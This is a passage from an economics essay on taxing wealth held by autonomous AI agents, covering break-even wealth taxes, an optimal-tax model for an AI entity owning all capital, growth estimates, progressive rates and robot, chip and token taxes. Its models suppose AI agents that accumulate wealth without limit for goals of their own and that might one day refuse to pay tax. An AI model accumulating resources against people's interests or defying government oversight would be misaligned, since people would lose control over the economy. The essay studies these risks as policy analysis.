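The same letter reports that the total wealth of US billionaires grew by 20% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. These figures include new billionaires and are not adjusted for inflation, so they overstate the growth of individual fortunes. Still, a rate based on a 43-year average would have been far too low to hold the billionaires' share steady in those three years.

The required rate also depends on how the government uses the revenue. Saez and Zucman point out that total wealth might not fall if the government put the proceeds into public investment, debt reduction or a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). If it invested all the revenue for the public, the break-even tax would still be 16.8% when AI agents hold 1% of wealth. Once they hold half, each percentage point of tax would lower the growth rate of their wealth by one point and raise everyone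 else's by one point, so 8.5% would be enough. The fund would need human managers, because otherwise it would also be AI-held wealth.

### The best tax on an AI system that owns everything

Korinek and Lockwood ask which tax would be best for people if a single AI entity already owned all the capital in the economy. In their model, people have no wages or assets and live entirely on the tax the entity pays.

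The entity starts each year with capital K. Production turns this into A × K, which includes the old capital that has not worn out. The entity then spends a fraction 1 − γ of the total on goals of its own, which the government can't tax and which do nothing for people. The more patient the entity, the closer γ is to 1 and the less it spends in this way. The government takes a share τ of the rest for people to consume, and the entity reinvests what is left:

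K(t+1) = (1 − τ) γA K(t)

Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree. A higher tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to tax later. In the basic version, people's well-being depends on the logarithm of their consumption, so a 1% increase is worth the same to them however rich they are. They also give each year's well-being a weight of β, slightly less than 1, relative to the year before.

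The best rate then follows from weighing a small tax increase. It raises consumption in every year in proportion to 1/τ. It also lowers the capital stock in proportion to 1/(1 − τ), and this loss builds up, so by year t it counts t times. Adding up all the years with their weights gives a gain of 1/[τ(1 − β)] and a loss of β/[(1 − τ)(1 − β)²]. The two are equal when

τ = 1 − β

Korinek and Lockwood take people's discount rate to be about 4% a year, so the best tax rate is also about 4%. That rate doesn't depend on A or γ, so it is the same whether the capital earns 5% or 100%.

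That result depends on the logarithm. If people are less willing to accept low consumption now in exchange for high consumption later, the best rate is τ = 1 − β^σ(γA)^(σ−1), where σ measures this willingness. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, β is 0.96, σ is 0.5 and γA is 1.2, so the capital would grow by 20% a year without tax. The best rate is then about 11%, because people know they will be much richer later and prefer to take more of the money now.

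Korinek and Lockwood call this a capital income tax, but it falls on the whole stock, because A × K includes the capital the entity started the year with, so it works like the tax on year-end wealth in the first table. An 11% rate takes about 13 out of every 120, which is nearly two-thirds of the year's income of 20. That is much heavier than the 21% US corporate tax, yet the capital still grows quickly.

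| Tax on year-end stock | Growth of the AI entity's capital |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 4% | 15% |
| 11% | 7% |
| 14.2% | 3% |
| 16.7% | 0% |

When the return is 20%, the tax rate that is best for people's consumption is below the break-even rate, because the model treats the growth of AI capital as good for people, who will tax it later. Slowing that growth to 3% would greatly reduce their later consumption. Under a 14.2% tax, they would start with about a third more to consume than under an 11% tax, but after seven years they would have less, and after 30 years people under the 11% tax would be consuming about 2.6 times as much.

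With the same preferences, the conflict disappears when the return is below about 10.5%, because the tax that is best for consumption already keeps the entity's growth under 3%.

The case for a lower tax depends on the entity continuing to pay forever, and it weakens if the entity might one day refuse. The entity would own all the capital and make all the investment decisions, and the government would rely on it for everything people consume. In the basic version of the model, a yearly chance h that payments stop for good has the same effect as making people less patient, and the best rate becomes 1 − β(1 − h). A 5% yearly chance would raise the best rate from 4% to about 9%, and a chance of about 11% would raise it to the 14.2% break-even rate. If a larger entity were more likely to refuse, the case for slowing its growth early would be stronger still.

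Korinek and Lockwood advise against starting now. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a shorter article for policymakers, argue that governments should avoid taxing AI capital while people still direct investment, because such a tax would slow productivity growth. They would keep it in reserve for AI systems that run companies by themselves, and it would then have to cover everything such a company accumulates, not just its accounting profit. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, which the article says had no input into the analysis.)

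Delaying the tax makes sense if the goal is revenue, since a larger stock of wealth yields more tax. It is riskier if the goal is to slow the growth of AI-held wealth, because a break-even tax only holds AI agents' share of wealth at the level it has already reached.

### How large might the growth gap be?

The 20% return in these examples is an illustration, and several researchers expect an automated economy to do much better. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be "many times higher than 5%".

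The most detailed recent estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. He started from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that AI systems and robots could do all the work, with no other new technology, and calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output in expanding itself. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build factories. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months, growing about 52% a year.

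Other estimates are for a single machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a robot that earns 200% a year and so pays for itself within six months. At that return, the break-even wealth tax would be 197% of the owner's wealth at the start of the year, and the break-even capital income tax would be 98.5%. Binder gives a more extreme example, in which a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

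Returns like these can't last, because they depend on robots being scarce. The six-week payback assumes that the robot's work is worth $30 an hour, and that price would fall once millions of robots could do the same work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts heavy investment in robots until the market is saturated. For this reason, Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into money, so his doubling times may overstate how fast a fortune would grow in value.

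Binder's estimates for the early years are also slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again, or about 19% growth a year followed by 41%. If returns followed the same path, the growth gap would start near the one in the 30-year example and then widen, so a wealth tax that was about right in the first few years would soon be too low.

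Several things could bring the return down later, or keep it from getting so high, including a remaining need for human labour. Binder argues this would matter less than it seems, because if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn new tasks from data. Capital and labour may need each other at any given level of automation, but machines take over more tasks as data accumulates, and capital eventually dominates production. How soon this happens is uncertain, partly because each extra piece of data may add much less than the one before.

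Wear and obsolescence reduce returns too. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, lose 30% of their value each year. An owner whose chips earned 50% before depreciation would have a return of only 20%. Faster technical progress would make old equipment lose value sooner.

Natural resources are a more distant limit. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%. They think it may stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Owners of land and minerals would by then receive most income, and building more machines would add little. Binder thinks only oil would run short early, and that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would still double in about two years.

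Some people doubt that growth of this kind will happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. It concluded that most were unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth was plausible, but that high confidence was not yet justified.

With estimates this far apart, a government would be unwise to write a single wealth tax rate into law. It could instead reset the rate each year to match the previous year's growth gap. Suppose AI agents held 10% of all wealth and paid a 17% tax, and their return jumped from 20% to 50%. Their wealth would grow by 33% in the year before the new rate applied, and their share would rise to about 12.5%.

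## Can progressive rates stop the most patient owner from ending up with everything, and at what cost?

The break-even rates above assume fixed saving habits, but many people save less when a tax cuts the reward for saving. Economic theory predicts that, without progressive taxes, the most patient owner eventually holds all the capital. A progressive tax can prevent this by making further saving unattractive to patient owners, but it may never deter an AI agent that wants wealth without limit.

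### Patience and ownership

Economists measure impatience with a discount rate, the lowest yearly return at which someone will leave money invested instead of spending it. A person with a discount rate of 4% adds to their capital when it earns more than 4% after tax and runs it down when it earns less.

The British mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people differed in patience, society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved this for an economy with limits on borrowing.

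If two owners have discount rates of 4% and 2%, and capital earns 5%, both save. The return falls as capital accumulates. When it reaches 4%, the less patient owner stops saving while the other continues. Once it drops below 4%, the less patient owner starts to spend their capital. Saving ends when the return reaches 2%, and by then the patient owner has everything. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that this happens within a finite time. A smaller difference in patience would slow the process, but the more patient owner would still end up with everything.

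If the return stayed at 5%, as it might under full automation, both owners could keep getting richer. Under a common assumption about preferences, each owner's wealth would grow at the return minus their discount rate, which is 3% a year for the patient owner and 1% for the other. The patient owner's share would still approach 100%.

A flat tax doesn't help the less patient owner. With a 50% capital income tax, capital has to earn 4% before tax to leave 2% after tax, so the patient owner stops accumulating sooner. But the less patient owner also gets only 2% and still runs down their capital.

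In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model a growing population in which newcomers arrive with no capital. They find that less patient people can sometimes keep some capital, so the most patient owner doesn't always end up with everything.

### Where a progressive tax stops each owner

A progressive tax gives owners different after-tax returns on the same asset. Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, showed that this can keep income spread among people who differ in patience. If total wealth is not growing, each owner stops accumulating when

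r(1 − m) = ρ

where m is the marginal tax rate on the owner's next dollar of income and ρ is the owner's discount rate. The patient are still the richest, but their higher tax rate discourages them from buying up everything else.

| Owner's discount rate | Marginal rate that stops them at a 5% return | At a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 80% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

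An owner with no impatience stops accumulating wealth only when the tax takes all of the next dollar. This owner most closely resembles an AI agent that wants wealth without limit. A 99% marginal rate would slow such an agent severely, but the agent would still rather keep one cent of each extra dollar than spend the dollar.

The condition is less demanding in a growing economy, because an owner's share can stop rising while their wealth still grows. In the 30-year example, an agent that reinvests everything stops gaining share when its average tax rate on all income reaches the break-even rate of 85%. A high marginal rate would discourage most people from saving long before their average rate got that high, but the tax slows the agent only by taking money it would have reinvested.

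Real tax schedules usually have a top bracket, and its rate limits how many people the tax can protect. Suppose the return falls as capital accumulates, and the top rate is 40%. The owner with a discount rate of 2% keeps accumulating until capital earns 3.3% before tax, or 2% after tax. But 3.3% is too little for the owner with a discount rate of 4%, who runs down their capital even if they pay no tax. The top rate has to exceed 50% for that owner to keep anything.

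In general, to stop the more patient owner from ending up with everything, the top tax rate must exceed 1 minus the ratio of the lower discount rate to the higher one. If the two owners' discount rates are 1% and 4%, the top tax rate must be above 75%. If the more patient owner's discount rate is 0.1%, it must be above 97.5%, and if that owner's discount rate is zero, no top tax rate below 100% is enough. With falling returns and no growth, one perfectly patient agent could displace every ordinary saver under almost any realistic tax schedule.

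Brackets also make the outcome harder to predict. Gerhard Sorger showed in 2002 that when the marginal tax rate is constant over a range of incomes, there can be infinitely many stable distributions of wealth. An owner whose after-tax return equals their discount rate throughout a bracket has no reason to build up or run down wealth within it, so their final wealth depends partly on how much they started with.

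Sarte also found that a more progressive tax can increase income inequality, and that inequality adjusts much more slowly than total income. So a government might have to wait years to find out whether a steeper schedule was working.

### Owners who value wealth for itself

Many rich people seem to save for reasons other than future spending. *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality* (Michau, Ono and Schlegl, 2023) studies people who enjoy owning wealth and who, as they get richer, care more about adding to it and less about consuming more. They resemble an AI agent with unlimited demand for resources more closely than Ramsey's patient saver does.

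In the basic model, families live forever, earn equal wages and have identical preferences. Whether their wealth diverges or converges depends on whether the return on wealth exceeds the growth rate of the economy, which is population growth plus productivity growth. If it does, families above a certain threshold of wealth get ever richer, while those below it sink to some low level. Two families with the same preferences can then end up at opposite extremes just because one started richer. If the return is lower than the growth rate, all families converge to the same wealth.

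The return depends on how much people save, and the economy can settle into either an equal state or an extremely unequal one. For some parameter values both are possible, and a few very large initial fortunes then lead it to the unequal state.

Ordinary people do surprisingly well in that state. The rich save so much that capital becomes abundant, wages are high and workers consume as much as the economy can sustain. Michau and colleagues therefore see a benefit in letting keen savers accumulate. But the benefit reaches people through wages, so it would mostly disappear if machines did all the work.

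They then simulated taxes in a more realistic version, where a fifth of families have the taste for wealth and keep that taste for three generations on average.

| | 2% yearly tax on wealth above $10 million | 50% tax on consumption above $200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | Falls persistently | Hardly changes |
| Capital stock | Permanently lower | Slightly higher |
| Main long-run winners | Upper-middle-class owners, who earn a higher return | Poorer households |
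| Main long-run losers | The very rich, and workers through lower wages | The very rich |

A 2% wealth tax has such a large effect because rich families respond by spending much more and saving far less. AI agents with nothing they wanted to consume would pay the 2% and reinvest the rest, which is why the same rate causes a delay of only about four years in the 30-year example. Human families in the model also eventually lose their taste for wealth and spend what their ancestors saved, whereas an AI agent might keep its goals indefinitely.

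### When wealth brings further advantages

Wealth can concentrate even if nobody decides to save more than anyone else. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) analyses the "yard-sale model", in which agents trade in random pairs. In each trade, a fair coin flip decides which agent wins a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth from the other. Nobody produces or consumes anything, so total wealth stays the same.

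Without redistribution, one agent eventually gets everything. To see why, suppose the stake is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, and that agent has 100. If they win one trade and then lose one, their wealth rises to 120 and then falls to 96. A trading partner with 10,000 risks only 0.2% of their wealth and can survive a far longer run of bad luck.

Boghosian and colleagues add a flat wealth tax at rate τ and share the revenue equally. Agents with above-average wealth pay more than they get back and the rest pay less, so the net tax is progressive even though the rate is flat. When trades are fair, any positive rate keeps one agent from taking everything.

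They next give the richer agent a better chance of winning, in proportion to the difference in wealth. The parameter ζ (zeta) measures the size of this advantage. Wealth stays spread out as long as ζ is no greater than τ. Above that threshold, a single agent holds a share of all wealth equal to

1 − τ/ζ

That agent ends up with half of everything if the advantage is twice the tax rate, and 90% if it is ten times the tax rate.

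While other agents own almost everything, the dominant agent's wealth grows at about ζ before tax. As its share c rises, the others have less to lose to it, and its growth rate falls to ζ(1 − c). Its share settles when this rate equals the tax rate, which gives the formula.

The same formula applies to the 30-year example, with the 17-point growth gap in place of ζ, if the government invests all the revenue for the public. A 10% tax on AI-held wealth would then hold the AI-held share at 1 − 10/17, or about 41%, and a 2% tax would hold it at about 88%. If people spent the money instead, neither rate would stop the share from approaching 100%. A tax below the break-even rate can therefore cap the AI-held share, but only if the revenue becomes capital that someone else controls.

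The yard-sale model is much too simple for a government to use in setting a rate. Boghosian and colleagues say it needs to include production and consumption before anyone uses it for policy, and they find it difficult to relate τ to real data. The outcome also depends on the kind of advantage the richer agent has. In an earlier version by other researchers, that advantage was the same however large the difference in wealth, and past the threshold one agent took everything.

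### The case for not taxing capital

The economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd made the best-known argument against taxing capital in the long run. In separate papers in the 1980s, they concluded that the best tax on capital eventually falls to zero.

Economists often explain the result by noting that a tax on returns compounds. At a 5% return, 100 grows to 432 in 30 years. A 40% tax cuts the return to 3%, and 100 grows to 243. After a century, the untaxed investment is almost seven times as large as the taxed one. A constant tax on capital income therefore works like a tax on consumption that rises the longer people wait to consume.

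Judd's result holds even for a government that wants to help only workers. In his main model, workers never save and capitalists never work. A tax on capitalists pays for transfers to workers, but it also reduces the capital that makes workers productive. Judd concluded that in the long run the damage to wages outweighs the transfers.

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow from the models that produced it. The result depends largely on how readily people shift consumption between years when the return on saving changes, which economists call the intertemporal elasticity of substitution.

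If this elasticity is below 1, capitalists who expect higher taxes later save more now to protect their future consumption. The extra capital raises wages and tax revenue for many years. A government that wants to help workers can exploit this by announcing taxes that keep rising. In Judd's main model with no other government spending, the best wealth tax then approaches 100%, and the capital stock approaches zero.

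If the elasticity is above 1, the best wealth tax eventually falls to zero, but it may take centuries to drop below 1%. Straub and Werning reach a similar conclusion about Chamley's model, which caps the tax rate on capital. If the elasticity is below 1 and government debt is high enough, the best policy can be to keep the tax at the cap forever.

Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both extremes come from a mathematical oddity of infinity that matters little for actual tax policy. The models also count only what people consume, so they leave out any value in keeping control of capital widely spread. And an agent that never consumes has no consumption to move between years, so the models imply neither a zero tax nor a near-100% tax on AI-held wealth.

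### The growth cost under full automation

Taxes that discourage saving do more lasting damage when capital alone drives growth. In the standard model of today's economy, long-run growth comes from better technology. If capital earns a third of all income and people save a fifth less, output ends up about 11% lower than it would have been but eventually grows as fast as before.

Under full automation, machines can build more machines without waiting for workers or new inventions, so the saving rate permanently affects the growth rate. If capital earns 20% a year and owners reinvest half of that, the economy grows by 10% a year. If they cut reinvestment by a fifth, to 40% of earnings, it grows by 8%. After 50 years, output is 60% lower than it would have been, and the loss keeps growing.

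Trammell and Patel acknowledge this drawback but still favour a progressive capital tax, because they see almost no other way to limit inequality. They add that any continual redistribution from fast-growing fortunes to people who save less will slow growth.

Koyuncu and Turnovsky, in *The Dynamics of Growth and Income Inequality Under Progressive Taxation*, also find that a more progressive income tax lowers both inequality and growth. They model a typical rich country where capital accumulation can sustain growth. Models that ignore how the tax changes people's working hours understate the long-run loss of growth by more than a quarter. The loss from changed working hours would matter little once machines did the work, but the tax's effect on saving would remain.

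The cost of a tax that applies only to AI-held wealth depends heavily on what happens to the revenue. Moving 100 from an AI agent that earns 20% to a public fund that earns 5% costs the economy 15 a year. If the fund also earned 20% and reinvested everything, growth would not fall. If people spent the 100, the economy would lose the full 20 a year.

Trammell and Patel suggest some taxes that do less harm to growth. They think inheritance taxes would do less to discourage saving, partly because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But thezvi doesn't expect AI systems or the very rich of that era to die, so there might be few inheritances to tax. A tax on land wouldn't reduce the amount of land, but it couldn't raise more than landowners earn from their land, which is a small share of total income today.

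### Who pays while people still work?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) objects that a tax on capital would hurt the workers it is meant to help. He accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, but he expects people to still have useful work for a long time. During that time, he argues, workers would bear much of the tax through lower wages.

He assumes that savers require a certain return, perhaps 3–5% after depreciation, and spend their money if they can't get it. Suppose they require 4%, and the government introduces a 20% capital income tax. Capital now has to earn 5% before tax. They save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much, and workers have fewer machines to work with.

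In a standard model without depreciation, where capital normally receives a third of all income, the tax makes the capital stock 28% smaller and wages 11% lower. Before the tax, workers earn about 66.7 out of an output of 100. After it, they earn 59.6 and the government collects 6, so they have only 65.6 even if the government gives them all the revenue.

The loss grows with capital's share of income. If that share is 60%, the same tax lowers wages by 28%. Albrecht adds that firms cut their use of capital more sharply when machines can easily replace workers. In his view, Trammell and Patel's argument is self-defeating, because the conditions that would make capital accumulate explosively would also make it shrink quickly when taxed.

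Trammell and Patel want governments to coordinate so that owners can't move their capital abroad to avoid the tax. Albrecht replies that even under a global tax, savers could spend their money instead of investing it, so the machines it would have funded would never be built.

He also doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. Unless machines can perfectly replace people, that would require capital to keep accumulating forever while still earning enough to cover depreciation and compensate savers for waiting. If AI equipment lost 30% of its value each year and savers required 3%, each new machine would have to earn at least 33% a year before depreciation, however many already existed. He thinks capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

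Trammell and Patel's essay contains much of a reply to Albrecht. They recommend the tax for a fully automated economy, where production no longer needs labour, and they openly accept that spreading ownership would slow growth. Albrecht measures inequality by how income is divided between workers and capital owners. He admits this is a big simplification, and it leaves out concentration among the owners. If capital's share of income settled at 80% and savers differed in patience, the economy would look much like Becker's, and the most patient owner could still end up with all the capital.

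Albrecht's mechanism is also weaker for AI agents that reinvest everything, because they would not switch to consumption when their after-tax return fell below 4%. The tax would still leave them with less to invest, and wages would rise more slowly if the government spent the revenue. If the government invested the revenue equally well, workers would have about as much capital to work with as before. While people still earn wages, a tax that applies only to AI-held wealth and funds public investment would therefore be much safer for workers than a general capital tax that funds spending.

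### Why not tax consumption instead?

A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, could avoid most of these costs. It reduces what people can buy by the same proportion whether they spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving.

But the same feature means that the tax doesn't stop concentration. Suppose one owner has 1,000, another has 10, and a tax doubles the price of everything they buy. Each can now buy half as much, but the richer owner still has 100 times as much as the poorer one, and the larger fortune can still grow faster. The equal payments help the poorer owner and slow the process, but Trammell and Patel say all capital still ends up in very few hands. To prevent this, they argue, the value today of all the taxes an owner will ever pay must be a larger percentage of wealth for richer owners.

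A progressive consumption tax could meet that condition if owners eventually spent their wealth. Trammell and Patel consider it roughly equivalent to a progressive tax on capital income, since people invest to consume later. But they warn that rich owners might delay spending until a government lowers the rate. In the simulation by Michau and colleagues, a 50% tax on high consumption also left wealth inequality almost unchanged.

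The equivalence fails for an AI agent that never consumes, because it never owes a consumption tax. Relying on such a tax, thezvi argues, would speed up the transfer of power to AI systems.

Trammell and Patel say that if spreading income were the only concern, the state might as well own all the capital and share the proceeds equally. AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another and decide what to produce. AIs would still hold the assets, although the public would own them.

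## What would taxes on robots, chips or AI output do to accumulation?

A government could also tax an AI agent's machines or the output it sells. Economists have studied robot taxes mainly as a way to protect wages, and the rates they recommend would hardly slow compounding.

### A tax on buying machines

If the government taxes machine purchases at rate t, each dollar of reinvested profit buys only 1/(1 + t) as many machines. The wealth of an AI agent that reinvests everything then grows at r/(1 + t) instead of r. A 100% tax would cut its growth from 20% to 10%. Cutting it to 3%, the growth rate of other wealth in the 30-year example, would take a tax of about 567%.

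That rate takes the same share of the agent's income as the 85% break-even capital income tax, although it sounds extreme. Out of every 20 in profit, 17 goes to the government and 3 to the machine maker. Unlike a consumption tax, it falls on what owners reinvest, not on what they consume.

The 567% figure ignores depreciation, which makes a big difference for chips. In the earlier example, chips earn 50% a year and lose 30% of their value, for a return of 20%. The agent must spend much of its earnings on replacements, which are also taxed. Its growth is 50%/(1 + t) − 30%, so a tax of about 52% cuts it to 3%. The government again collects about 17 a year from every 100 of capital, but at a lower rate on many more purchases.

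| Purchase tax | Growth with machines that never wear out | Growth with chips that earn 50% and lose 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 19% | 17.6% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 52% | 13.2% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 10% | −5% |
| 567% | 3% | −22.5% |

The real slowdown would probably be smaller. If every buyer paid the tax, companies would build fewer machines, the work those machines do would become more expensive, and the return on them would partly recover. The agent could also buy other assets. If land and housing still earned 5%, a tax on machines could not push its growth below 5%, so it would still gain on owners whose wealth grew by 3%. And if the law taxed each sale instead of each finished machine, an agent that owned a robot factory could avoid the tax by building robots for its own use.

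A purchase tax also does not apply to machines an agent already owns. It may even make early owners richer, because buyers will pay more for a used robot when a new one costs twice as much.

### Yearly levies and caps

A yearly levy on installed machines also falls on existing owners. It works like a wealth tax on one kind of asset, so a levy of 17% of value would cut growth from 20% to 3%. A fixed fee per chip would be simpler to collect but would take a larger share of an old chip's value. If a $30,000 chip lost 30% of its value each year, a yearly fee of $5,100 would take 17% of its value at first and about 50% after three years, which would give owners a reason to scrap chips that still worked.

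Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, has proposed taxing a robot's owner on roughly the salary of the workers it replaced, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. He took the idea from a Swiss tax on the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. If a $100,000 robot replaced a worker who earned $40,000, a 25% tax would cost the owner $10,000 a year, or 10% of the robot's price. But an AI agent would owe no tax on machines that did work no person had ever done, because they would have replaced no salary.

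A government could also limit the number of machines directly. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, discuss a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would cap total production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would bid for tradable permits to build them, and the public would receive the revenue as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a tax on robots and compute that funds equal payments to everyone. They think the permit system would be harder to evade than the tax, because companies would have to buy a permit before building anything.

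A cap lets the government set how fast the number of machines grows without having to predict the return, because the permit price adjusts. Under a tax, the government sets the price and has to guess the growth. But a cap on the total doesn't determine who owns the machines. AI agents that reinvested everything could outbid people for permits, so their share would keep rising even if the total grew by only 3% a year. To prevent this, the government would also have to limit how many permits AI agents could hold.

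### Taxes on AI output

A token tax lowers the return on AI output that a company sells. Suppose an AI-run company has 100 of capital, annual sales of 50 and costs of 30. It earns 20 and grows by 20%. If it can't raise its prices, a 34% tax on sales takes 17 and cuts its growth to 3%. But if half of its revenue came from using its computing power for its own trading, the tax would take only 8.5 and growth would be 11.5%.

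In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) set out a detailed plan for a token tax and urge researchers to work on its unsolved problems. An AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so the company couldn't escape the tax by moving its data centres. The tax would apply only to companies above a certain revenue and only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

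With this exemption, the tax would barely slow compounding. An AI-run company could sell to other businesses, use the rest of its computing power itself and owe nothing. Irwin and colleagues aim instead to replace lost taxes on wages while people are still the main consumers. They deliberately leave aside an economy in which AI systems consume much of the output.

To stop companies from under-reporting tokens, they propose an audit with up to three steps:

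1. The cloud provider that runs the model compares the company's token count with its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If it can't verify the count, it charges a standard rate based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that also fails, outside auditors examine how the model generates its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two steps are unsolved research problems. A model can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and some models produce hidden reasoning tokens that an outside auditor can't see. A company might also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Ordinary invoice checks could probably catch some of this, since the tax is a percentage of the bill, but they would miss computing that a company never sells.

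The audit also depends on a cloud provider, so it wouldn't cover a company that runs models on its own hardware. Irwin and colleagues suggest building monitoring into the hardware and keeping an international register of advanced chips. A token tax that covered self-hosted models would therefore need many of the same enforcement tools as a chip tax.

Growiec and colleagues give another reason to doubt token taxes in the long run. In their model, production requires both physical capital and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Software can easily be copied onto any available hardware, so AI becomes abundant and the supply of hardware limits production. The share of income going to AI software falls towards zero, while the share going to physical capital, including chips and robots, approaches 100%. A tax on AI services may at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because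 fewer people own AI companies, but the income it taxes eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

This conclusion is too strong for most real token taxes. A customer's bill for tokens covers the chips and electricity as well as the software, so a tax set as a percentage of the bill would still capture some of the income from hardware.

Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AI systems own a growing share of capital and reinvest the income in more chips and robots. Inequality among people might then fall even as people's share of the economy shrank towards zero. A government that judged its robot tax only by inequality among people could think the tax was working while AI systems came to hold most of the wealth.

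### Robot taxes that protect wages

Most economists start from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result that a government should not tax goods that businesses use to make other goods, because such taxes reduce what the economy can produce. The case for a robot tax therefore needs a reason for an exception, and the usual one is that the tax can narrow wage gaps.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they could do. If it supports low earners generously, highly paid workers may cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, so highly paid workers have less reason to do this and the government can give routine workers more.

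In a 2020 revision, the economists matched the model to US data. The best robot tax was 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade and 0.6% in the third. It then fell to zero, because the workers who had chosen routine jobs before the policy began had retired. Younger workers can still choose their occupation, and the government would rather encourage them to learn non-routine skills. The US tax system already taxed robots at an effective rate of about 1.8%.

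In the 30-year example, AI agents would come to hold half of all wealth about two years later under a 5.1% purchase tax, or nearly five years later if they invested only in fast-depreciating chips. The model wasn't built to study this kind of growth. Each period lasts a decade, robots wear out completely within that period, and nobody accumulates them.

Costinot and Werning also arrive at low rates, using a different method. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* derives formulas that need only a few measurements of how robots affect wages at different income levels. These put the best robot tax between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. Even with a 3.7% tax collected every year, AI-held wealth would still grow by 16.3% a year. The formulas also show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality rises, but a tax meant to hold down the AI-held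 share would have to rise if automation widened the growth gap.

*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023) finds that the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they get cheaper. But it finds almost no extra benefit from taxing robots differently from other equipment, since changes to the income tax achieve most of the gains.

Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, compare robot taxes with taxes on capital income, unskilled wages and consumption. They find that when automation becomes more productive, the best long-run robot tax is zero because the tax harms investment. They favour a higher consumption tax if machines can easily replace unskilled workers, with the extra revenue going to the workers who lose out.

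In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) also study when a government should start to tax AI. They divide workers into cognitive and manual, and assume that AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual ones. As long as cognitive workers are better off than manual workers, AI narrows the wage gap, so the government should subsidise it. Once cognitive wages have fallen so far that cognitive workers consider manual jobs, the government should tax AI and subsidise traditional capital. The result is the same if everyone also receives a basic income. They don't calculate a tax rate.

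A government that followed this advice might speed up the growth of AI-held wealth for years. The trigger for the tax is a change in relative wages, which could come long before or long after AI agents own much of the economy.

### Which tax should come first?

Korinek and Lockwood recommend different taxes for two stages of AI development. In the first stage, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

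| Tax | What it falls on | When to use it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI output that consumers buy | First stage | Sales to businesses and an AI agent's own use |
| Robot services tax | Robot work that consumers buy, such as cleaning | First stage | Robots that build more robots |
| Compute tax | Chips and other computing hardware | Mainly second stage | Other assets, such as robots and land |
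| Robot tax | Robots | Mainly second stage | Other assets, such as chips and land |

Taxes on final AI services work like consumption taxes, and governments could collect them through existing sales or value added taxes. Taxes on chips and robots discourage productive investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for the second stage, and would then tax only the robots that autonomous AI systems own. According to Transformer, the AI company Anthropic has suggested a similar order, with a tax on tokens sold to end users first and a tax on hardware if AI systems become major consumers of resources.

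Korinek and Lockwood allow some exceptions. A government might tax machines earlier if it couldn't raise enough from consumption, or if it wanted to steer companies towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

This order is weak because it exempts business investment during the years when AI agents would be building up their wealth. An AI-run company that buys chips to earn money for more chips looks much like any other growing business. A government may not be able to tell from the company's accounts whether it will eventually produce goods for people or use everything itself, and so could have trouble knowing when the second stage has begun. It could at least start a register of chips during the first stage, taxed at a rate of zero, so that it could act quickly later.

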